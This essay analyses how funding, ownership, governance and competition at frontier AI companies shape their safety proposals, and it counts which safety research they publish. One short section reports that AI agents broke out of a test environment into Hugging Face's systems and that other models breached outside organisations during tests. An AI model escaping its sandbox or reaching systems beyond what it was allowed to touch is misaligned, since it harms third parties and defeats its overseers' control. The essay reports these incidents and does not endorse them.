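# How incentives inside AI companies shape their safety proposals, and what outsiders can add

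## AI developers, their incentives and what counts as a safety proposal

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies sell AI systems, do much of the research on making them safe, propose many of the policies that would govern them, and hold most of the information that anyone checking their work would want. An insider (a person who works for a frontier developer or owns a stake in one) therefore usually has a conflict of interest when recommending a way to make AI safer, because what they stand to gain or lose could sway their judgement. The advice may still be correct and sincere, just as a patient may need an operation even though the surgeon recommending it has a conflict of interest.

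How strong the conflict is depends on who funds each company, who owns it and who can overrule its managers.

### Money and ownership

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing fast or keeps raising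 money.

Its staff own shares too. Lock-up rules bar most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, but employees other than the founders could sell as much as a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven co-founders held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September, including some stock options and unvested stock. Each founder's holding is worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price.

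OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. In November it raised $11 billion, the first part of a funding round that values it at $1.25 trillion, after initially seeking at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion (Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026)). It has delayed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in September that safety concerns made it a bad time to go public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) also reports that investors showed less interest in the funding round than the company had expected. A Wall Street Journal report, carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $50 billion at the end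 of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

The other three are part of larger businesses. xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta builds its models in-house. TheWrap pointed out that Google and Meta, unlike the start-ups, can pay for AI research with money from their other businesses. They are still spending on a similar scale. Alphabet expected capital expenditure of $195 to $205 billion for 2026 and Meta expected $130 to $145 billion, much of it on AI.

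These companies are also linked by ownership. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of its stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Alphabet therefore owns one frontier developer outright and a large stake in a competitor.

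### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The law gives them a lot of discretion in how they do this. Directors of an ordinary company, by contrast, may have a duty to accept a high enough takeover bid even if they think the buyer will do harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have each also added governance arrangements of their own.

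A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the company reorganised in 2025, California's attorney general attached conditions. One of them, in the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), requires the operating company's board to consider only the mission, and no stockholder's financial interest, on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees that work. The *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from the campaign group Not For Private Gain describes the committee's mandate as including the power to stop a model's release, though the word "supposedly" shows some doubt about how far that power goes in practice.

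There are two reasons for the doubt. First, the two boards had almost the same members at the time of the reorganisation, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The one exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who heads the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board. Second, the Foundation, whose job is to put the mission ahead of the stockholders, is itself one of the largest stockholders. Its OpenAI shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

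Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a different division of power. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. People who buy the ordinary shares cannot outvote either group.

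Anthropic's trust cannot fill a majority of board seats on its own, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and the shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the board. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

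Anthropic's structure gives good protection against impatient outside investors but less against its own founders. Whether that is a strength depends on how much one trusts the founders. *Who controls powerful AI?* (Reuters, in The Standard, 2026) described the arrangement as insulation that lets the company pursue what it believes is best for humanity. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, argued that the same share classes leave public shareholders with no voice, so they must take the founders' good intentions on faith.

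### July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack did little damage. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI "could kill us all" within the decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within hours.

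### The incentives and who feels them

Investors' returns matter most to executives, who have to raise the next round of money, and to anyone paid in shares. Anthropic has acknowledged the conflict to prospective investors, telling them that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon business at a cost to near-term shareholder value. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That removes much of the private gain, but a founder who plans to donate shares still has a reason to want their price to rise.

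Competition for customers puts pressure on product teams and on whoever decides when a model is ready. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding tools, and its sales stalled after customers showed little enthusiasm for a new model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University has asked whether American companies will loosen their models' restrictions when rivals, including Chinese developers, offer models that answer anything. The most awkward example is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors. In his essay, Amodei wrote that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic's share filing came six weeks later, and thezvi interprets it to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

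Companies also compete for staff, which gives employees some leverage, and many employees have strong convictions. Coxon was one of several people who resigned from AI companies and issued public warnings. People can also want to build faster out of conviction. On the day of the listing, Amodei spoke about his father, who died of a disease that later became curable, and about what AI could do for medicine.

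Reputation is a commercial asset, above all for a company whose selling point is caution. After Amodei's essay appeared, the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap, "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for." Executives and communications staff feel the pressure to protect it most, which gives them more reason to do safety work that outsiders can see than work nobody will notice.

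Legal exposure falls on directors, lawyers and, in the end, shareholders. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic also warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. These risks give a company good reason to prevent accidents. They may also give it reason to be careful about what its researchers write down, since the lawsuit depends partly on what the developers knew.

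Relations with government mainly concern executives and policy staff. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over military use of its models, and President Trump dismissed Amodei's warnings in September. The companies also want things from Washington. Amodei's plan, for example, depends on competitors cooperating in ways that antitrust law may forbid without government help.

### Research, practice and structure

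A safety proposal is any measure that someone suggests for reducing harm from AI. A useful way to sort proposals is by what they would change.

A research programme aims to produce knowledge or techniques. Amodei promised on listing day that Anthropic would keep investing in alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. If the research succeeds, everyone knows more, but the company keeps the same owners and powers.

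A company practice changes how a developer handles its models. The leading example from September 2026 is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei's plan would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI said it would follow. Both promises are voluntary commitments, which no law enforces. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution observed that the companies control the whole arrangement until they settle and publish the details.

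Structural reform changes who controls, owns or funds AI development, or who is liable when it goes wrong. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested that governments do more to hold AI companies responsible for the risks of their technology. If that meant making developers pay for the harm their models cause, shareholders would bear part of the cost of a reckless release that now falls on the public.

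A proposal written as a law can be either a company practice or a structural change. The AI Kill Switch Bill, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down a dangerous model. That is a company practice with legal force, and it leaves ownership and control unchanged. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, is structural because it would take the decision to build superintelligent systems away from companies altogether. Embedded evaluators who can only observe and report also leave control with the company, but a statute that let them block a release would be structural because it would give them some of that control.

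### What would show that an incentive mattered

If a safety proposal benefits the company that made it, that is weak evidence that the company's incentives shaped it, because a company that ignored its own interests would sometimes propose the same thing. An observation is evidence of such influence only if it is more likely when incentives shaped the proposal than when they didn't. Three comparisons can meet that standard.

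One comparison is between firms whose interests differ. If the companies that would gain from a rule support it and those that would lose oppose it, while their technical staff hold much the same view of the danger, interest is the more likely explanation for their positions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, attacked the idea of an antitrust waiver because it would let a few powerful companies write the rules for everyone. His company might well be outside that group, so his objection fits his interest just as the proposal fits Anthropic's. His objection could still be correct. Cross-ownership makes the comparison harder, because Google owns part of Anthropic and so doesn't judge a rule that helps Anthropic quite as an independent competitor would.

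Another approach is to compare what insiders and outsiders propose for the same problem. Amodei began with evaluators inside the companies, then proposed shared standards and agreements between governments. Wachter focused on responsibility for risks and limits on the electricity and water that data centres use. Incentives may explain the difference, but insiders also know the systems better, and a professor of regulation may favour regulation just as an engineer may favour tests. The comparison is more convincing when both sides have the same information, or when a person changes sides and their opinion changes too.

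The remaining comparison is of one company before and after a cost appears, while its leaders and their stated beliefs stay roughly the same. Kreps similarly argued that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit starts to cost money. Amodei supplied a baseline for Anthropic on the day its shares began trading. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and not to bend to business or political pressure. The share filing, as thezvi reads it, was more guarded, saying that Anthropic would take on embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but that a general slowdown would have to include the whole industry. The two statements are compatible, since a company can hold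 back an unsafe model without slowing down in general. A later retreat from either would be evidence that incentives had influenced Anthropic if it followed a lost contract or a falling share price, but much weaker evidence if new research had meanwhile shown the danger to be smaller.

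## How incentives turn into arguments

A company's interests can shape its safety proposals without anyone lying. People decide whether to join and stay. Those who stay form beliefs about what is dangerous and what would help. Managers choose which of their ideas to publish or lobby for, and competition limits how much the company can spend on any of them. Each of these four steps can tilt the result a little in the company's favour. Because the causes differ, fixing one may not fix the others.

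### Who joins and who stays

People who think nobody should build frontier AI are unlikely to apply for jobs building it, while those who think it will be built anyway, and that careful people should be the ones to do it, have a good reason to apply. The opinions of a company's staff therefore differ from those of the wider field even before the company pays them. This is a selection effect, a bias that comes from how the members of a group were selected.

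Suppose that 100 researchers are evenly split between those who want development to stop and those who want careful companies to carry on. Five of the 50 who want a stop take jobs at a frontier developer, along with 25 of the 50 who want to carry on. If three of the five later resign in protest, 25 of the remaining 27 staff, or 93%, favour carrying on. An outsider who surveyed them would find a near-consensus among the people who know the systems best, although nobody has changed their mind and the field is still evenly split. Public resignations such as Jacob Coxon's warn the public, but they also leave the company with fewer people who share the worry.

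Frontier AI developers attract many people who take the danger of AI seriously and also believe that their own employer reduces it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to set up what they presented as a more cautious company. Safety advocates have often regarded a job on a developer's policy team as a good career move, whereas an anti-smoking campaigner who joined a tobacco company's lobbying team would probably be accused of changing sides. Employees who believe their company makes AI safer would probably be keen on better research and tests, and less keen on a rule that stopped the company from building.

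### What people come to believe

Once people have joined an AI company, their role can change how they read the evidence. Motivated reasoning means unknowingly weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion that suits oneself. The best experiments on it concern lawsuits and company accounts rather than AI, but they also involve someone with a stake in the answer judging an uncertain question.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a road accident. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew that a judge had already ruled on the same papers. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and earned money or course marks if the guess was close. The pair then had half an hour to settle. Every five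 minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in notional legal fees, and if time ran out, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

In the 26 pairs that just read the papers and negotiated, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, both students first had to write down the weaknesses of their own case. The gap between their guesses averaged only $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, the same researchers had tried just telling people about the bias, but this made no difference because people expected their opponent to be biased and thought they were immune.

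These results alone don't prove that the role causes the bias and the bias causes the deadlock, since a stubborn person might both guess high and refuse to settle. An earlier experiment with the same case, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), addressed this problem by varying when participants learned their role, as the economist David Autor explains in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Some learned it before they read the papers, and others only after they had read them and made their guesses. The experiment was based on the idea that people find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to revise a fair estimate they have already made. Babcock and colleagues concluded that the bias did cause the failures to settle. If the same holds for AI companies, a researcher who studied the risks before joining one may judge them more evenly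 than a colleague who learned about them on the job.

Auditors are a closer comparison, because their profession requires them to judge a client's accounts impartially while the client pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the rest read that they worked for an outside investor who was thinking of buying into it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others (p = .037, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time if the role made no difference). The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that difference was not statistically significant.

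An eight-point gap is modest, but the auditors had good reason to guard against bias. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. The conflict of interest was also imaginary, since no real client was involved.

Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments to find out which part of working for someone produces the bias. In one, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company, or agents who advised them. After advising their client, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and they earned a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents were about $4.2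 million below the experts' figure, but they estimated that their role had lowered their valuation by only $0.13 million.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee had nothing to gain from favouring their client but did so anyway. The bias persisted in the last experiment, where every agent received a fixed fee and some never met their client. A few minutes of friendly conversation with the client didn't significantly increase it. When asked to bet on their own accuracy, 57% of the agents wagered that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

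This means that taking away AI company employees' shares might not remove their bias, since having a side may be enough to cause it. An outsider who works for a campaign group may be biased for the same reason. But the experiments can't show that money is harmless, because the agents' fees varied by a few dollars, while Anthropic's founders have billions at stake.

Some evidence also suggests that skill helps. A laboratory study of European auditors, *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?*, found that expertise reduced unconscious bias when they judged whether a company could stay in business. Babcock and colleagues were less hopeful about experience, because a lawyer who keeps losing in court can blame the judges. Auditors and lawyers do sometimes learn that they were wrong, when a company collapses or a court rules against them. Researchers who estimate the chance of an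 AI catastrophe get much less such feedback, so their expertise may protect them less. Any company could easily copy the remedy that worked best in the negotiation study by having its staff write down the weaknesses of their own safety case before defending it.

### What management publishes

Staff produce more ideas than a company ever puts its name to. A simple model shows what happens when managers choose among them with the company's interests in mind. Let the company's gain from a reform be

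V = −C + R + pL

where C is what the reform costs the company itself, R is what the company gains because the reform raises its rivals' costs, p is the chance that the reform takes the place of a stricter rule, and L is what that stricter rule would have cost the company.

Suppose a law requires audits that the firm already performs. With invented numbers, complying takes a little paperwork (C = 1), the firm gains because rivals without an audit team are hurt more (R = 2), and the law has a 30% chance of preventing a rule that would cost the firm 10. Then V = −1 + 2 + 0.3 × 10 = +4. Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its models cause even if it had not been careless. That might cost the firm 10 and hurt rivals enough to bring it a gain of 1. There is no stricter rule to prevent, so p = 0 and V = −10 + 1 = −9.

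Suppose the staff sincerely believe in both of these reforms and in three others. The table adds a score for how much each would help the public. All of its numbers are invented.

| Proposal | C | R | p | L | V | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the firm already performs | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 10 | +4 | 3 |
| Reporting of accidents | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | +1 | 4 |
| Government money for safety research | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | +1 | 3 |
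| A regulator's power to block releases | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | −4 | 7 |
| Strict liability | 10 | 1 | 0 | – | −9 | 8 |

If managers publish only the proposals with V above zero, the public hears about audits, accident reports and research money. The employees' arguments for these proposals may be accurate and sincere, but the public still sees a biased sample of what the staff believe. The five proposals have an average benefit of 5, while the three published ones average 3.3. A reader who assumed the published list contained the staff's best ideas would conclude that no stronger proposal was worth considering.

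The published list comes out weaker here because I-for-the-public and cost-to-the-company go together in these numbers.

Managers sort proposals by what they do for the company, and the reforms that would help the public most are also the ones that would cost the company most. If the cheapest reforms were the most useful, managers would let the best ideas through. The harm to public debate therefore depends on how far the company's interests diverge from the public's.

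Incentives can shape research without anyone vetoing a project. A manager can give one project more staff and computing power than another. Employees can avoid topics that they guess will get a paper stuck in legal review, apart from any formal limits on what they may say. The essay *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* criticized the companies for being "highly selective in what they publicize". A Google DeepMind employee replied that most of the essay's charges would apply equally well to individual safety researchers. The author agreed, but thought the problem was worse in companies because they have much more money and power. The employee has a point, since academics and campaigners also choose which findings to promote. Their choices do less damage to public knowledge where other people can study the same question, which is often impossible when a company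 holds the evidence.

### Where the terms of the model come from

The term R comes from the economics of competition. A firm that wants to hurt its rivals can sell below cost until they give up, which economists call predatory pricing. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) described another method, which is to make the rivals' business more expensive. Salop and Scheffman (1987) listed its advantages: the threat is credible, the plan can be profitable even if the rivals stay in the market, and the firm doesn't necessarily need to have market power already. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, add that the firm can profit immediately, whereas predatory pricing means losses first. They trace the idea to a 1968 article about an American mining company and the use of wage negotiations to raise the cost of labour.

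Regulation can have the same effect. A compulsory audit costing every developer $20 million a year would be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $40 million. When Aidan Gomez complains that powerful companies write the rules for everyone, he is objecting to R in the model.

A critique published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed the theory, arguing that stories about raising rivals' costs are no more valid than the stories about predatory pricing that had already fallen out of favour. R is also hard to predict in AI. A rule that binds American developers but not Chinese ones could make R negative, because it would put the company at a disadvantage. A developer's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence of a plot against smaller firms unless the rule costs those firms more.

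In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why sincere and self-interested groups often support the same rules. Baptists supported American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed the bootleggers' competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, which made it easy for politicians to vote for laws that also suited the bootleggers. An AI company may employ both kinds of people. The safety team writes an honest case for audits, and the commercial side has no reason to object. One person can also have both motives, such as a founder who fears AI and owns a lot of stock.

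*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models self-regulation that forestalls a law. In the model, members of the public who want a strict law must pay to organise and lobby for it. If an industry cleans itself up enough, the remaining gains are no longer worth the effort, and the campaign never starts. The industry accepts a small cost to avoid a larger one. The paper tests the idea on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and finds that firms cut their releases when the threat grew.

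Maxwell and colleagues also found conditions under which everyone gains from such a bargain, because the public gets cleaner air without a political fight. Similarly, if a stricter AI law has little chance of passing, a voluntary audit now may be better than a long campaign that fails. The bargain is bad for the public when the strict law would have passed and been worth having.

Outsiders can also test the model by watching whether a company still supports a reform after the threat of a stricter rule disappears. Suppose a reform has C = 3 and R = 2, with the same 30% chance of preventing a rule that costs 10. Then V = +2, and the company supports the reform. If the stricter rule fails in the legislature, pL disappears and V falls to −1. A company that backed the reform only to avoid the stricter rule should then lose interest, while one that backed it for the public's sake should continue.

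### What competition makes affordable

A company may want to take a safety measure but be unable to afford it alone. Consider a three-month wait before each release, again with invented numbers. The delay costs the company 2. If its rivals don't wait, they also take customers worth 5, so R = −5 and V = −7. If a law makes everyone wait, the company loses no customers to rivals and V rises to −2. If the law also has a 30% chance of displacing a rule that would cost the company 10, V rises to +1. The company's staff, their beliefs and the delay are the same in all three cases. A promise that depends on competitors doing the same may therefore be sincere, but it is also convenient, because the company can make it without expecting to have to act on it.

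An AI developer can have reason to spend too little on safety even without competition from other developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows this mathematically for a single developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage, not the developer.

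Events in the model happen in a fixed order. The provider decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency decides whether to do more safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Safety training means collecting examples and training the model on them. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/N^β, with N = k + n^ρ

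Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b/N^β is the extra cost of accidents, which shrinks as the effective amount of safety data N grows. The agency supplies k of that data and the provider supplies n. The exponent β sets how quickly extra data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, accounts for the provider's general data fitting an agency's business less well than the agency's own data.

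The provider earns nothing directly from preventing accidents. It gains only by charging the agencies a higher fee for a safer model, which is worth more to them. Because it bargains with them over that fee, it gets only a share φ of the added value, but it pays the full cost of its training. With flat subscription fees, and as long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as much in training as would maximise the profits of the whole industry. If φ and ρ are both one half (invented values), it invests a quarter of that profit-maximising amount. It invests even less if it charges for each token, the small unit of text in which developers usually measure use.

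The agencies would together be willing to pay for more training by the provider, but each negotiates separately, so nobody collects the money. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. While the agencies are doing their own training, they make up exactly what the provider leaves out, so the chatbot is no less safe and the loss is mostly duplicated work. The provider's decision determines how safe the chatbot is only when the provider trains it so much that the agencies stop. Whether the provider then does too little depends on its bargaining power and on how hard the agencies compete.

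Competition between the agencies pushes each of them to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits, because a safer chatbot wins customers from the others. But it can also lower their profits, which gives them less reason to invest. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce investment, and they raise it when they are strict enough to require a change. If the standards are too strict, though, the agencies may stop using the provider's AI model, or the provider may leave the market.

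Tsoy's model covers everyday failures and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It assumes that accidents become rarer smoothly and predictably as training data grows, which fits a chatbot that gives bad advice reasonably well but is a poor fit for AI agents that break out of a test environment. It also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and its main measure of welfare doesn't count the harm that accidents do to consumers. Unlike Tsoy's provider, real developers compete with each other and face lawsuits and bad publicity, though Tsoy finds similar results in a version where the provider is liable for accidents. The most useful lesson is that the party that pays for an accident may not be the one that could prevent it most cheaply, in which case the provider's good intentions have to make up for a missing financial incentive.

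### Profit pressure and the attention paid to internal rules

Critics argue more broadly from these pressures that every company that stays at the frontier ends up behaving like a profit-maximiser, whatever its founders wanted. Training frontier models costs so much that only investors and large technology companies can pay for it, and they expect a return. If a developer seemed likely to shelve a model that had cost billions, its backers could move their money and computing power to a competitor. On this view, a company's unusual board or trust survives because it has not yet got in the way of its backers' returns.

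The critics also say that the public looks in the wrong place. Nonprofit boards and published safety policies are interesting to read about, and companies are happy to discuss them, so journalists and safety researchers spend their time on who sits on the board or whether the latest policy is stricter than the last. Yet a company can rewrite its own policy, and no one outside can enforce it. Legislators who see an elaborate policy may decide that the problem is under control. If they use it as the first draft of a law, they start with options the company was already comfortable with. The critics make an exception for technical research, where profit and safety align because a more reliable model is also a better product.

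The critics' favourite example is from OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but within days pressure from employees and investors had restored him and reshaped the board, as *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* recounts.

Investors won't always get their way. Defenders of the companies can argue that people with a mission do resist pressure from investors. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that abandons the goals they joined for may lose them to a rival. Impatient shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, and Google and Meta have income from other businesses.

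OpenAI's staff used their leverage to bring back the chief executive whom the safety-minded board had removed. Many of them may have believed that this was best for the mission, but it was also best for the value of their shares. Even founders who can't be outvoted can run out of money, and Anthropic's computing bills make that a real constraint. Many people who join these companies also believe that one has to be at the frontier to make AI safe. Anyone who believes this will see growth as part of the mission, so the mission gives them little reason to resist commercial pressure.

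Internal policies also have more value than critics allow. A company that has run a test for two years has shown that it is practical, which makes it harder for other companies to tell legislators otherwise. Whether such policies delay laws or help them pass probably depends on whether people outside the companies are pushing for a law at the same time.

The V model leaves all of this out, because it treats the company as a single actor that cares only about money. One can add the mission by giving the public benefit B a weight w, so that the company supports a reform whenever V + wB is above zero. In the invented table, a regulator's power to block releases has V = −4 and B = 7. A company with w = 0.6 would support it, since −4 + 4.2 = +0.2, but would reject strict liability, since −9 + 4.8 = −4.2. Outsiders could not infer anything about w from the company's support for audits, because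 audits pay for themselves. They could infer something only from its support for a reform that costs it money. This is Sarah Kreps's test of a public benefit corporation, put in the model's terms.

Even this version has gaps. Employees and executives may have different values of w, and the published position depends on who wins the argument between them. Supporting a costly reform can also earn the company trust, which is worth money but isn't in the formula. Most importantly, nobody knows the true values of C and B, so the company's own people have to estimate them, and they are subject to the bias that Moore and colleagues measured. Suppose they put the cost of the regulator's blocking power at 9 instead of 8, and its benefit at 6 instead of 7. With w still at 0.6, the total falls from +0.2 to −1.4. The company now opposes a reform that it would have supported on the correct figures, and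 its staff can explain why in good faith.

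## Which safety research companies do and publish

If companies favour safety proposals that suit them, their papers should concentrate on problems whose solutions improve their products, and few should deal with the harm those products do once people are using them. Papers are easy to count, so several groups have checked whether they do follow this pattern.

### The counts

The largest count of company papers is by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.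 A language model then sorted these into eight categories. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and testing, and most of the testing took place before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Overall, safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

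Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to high-risk uses and harms after release, such as "clinician", "phishing" and "sycophancy" (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). They found such work in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The team's summary, AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), wrongly concludes from this that 96% of the companies' safety output addresses only concerns that arise before release. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety.

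The gap is only two percentage points, but the breakdown by area is more revealing. The table shows the paper counts from Strauss and colleagues as a share of each group's total output, which was 1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities after adjusting for authorship.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
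| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Companies wrote about medicine and misinformation less than half as often as universities did, but about accuracy twice as often. Accuracy here means coding errors and hallucinations, the false statements a model presents as fact. A chatbot that makes things up is a worse product, so a company gains directly from fixing it. The two groups hardly differ on persuasion and sycophancy, though with only six company papers, a couple more would change that comparison. No paper in either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

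*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an earlier count from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covered 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers assigned each paper to the best-fitting category based on its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. Of the papers, 39% were about better ways of training models on human feedback, 24% were about interpretability, 13% were about robustness, which means keeping a model reliable when it is given unusual or hostile inputs, and 11% were about tests for dangerous properties. No other category exceeded 4%. There were no papers on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other, or on "control", which means keeping a model from doing damage even if its goals are bad.

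The figures from Delaney and colleagues show how companies divided their effort within the kind of safety research the companies talk about most. They can't show whether companies neglect harms after release, because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left those out.

Neither count includes unpublished work, and companies have several reasons not to publish. Research on robustness might help attackers, and a technique that makes a model safer may also make it better, so a company may want to keep it from competitors. Google DeepMind's output of public papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues mention reports that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. Each paper could have only one category, so several papers on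 sycophancy were listed under alignment even though they also concern users. Delaney and colleagues missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, partly because its title contained none of their search terms.

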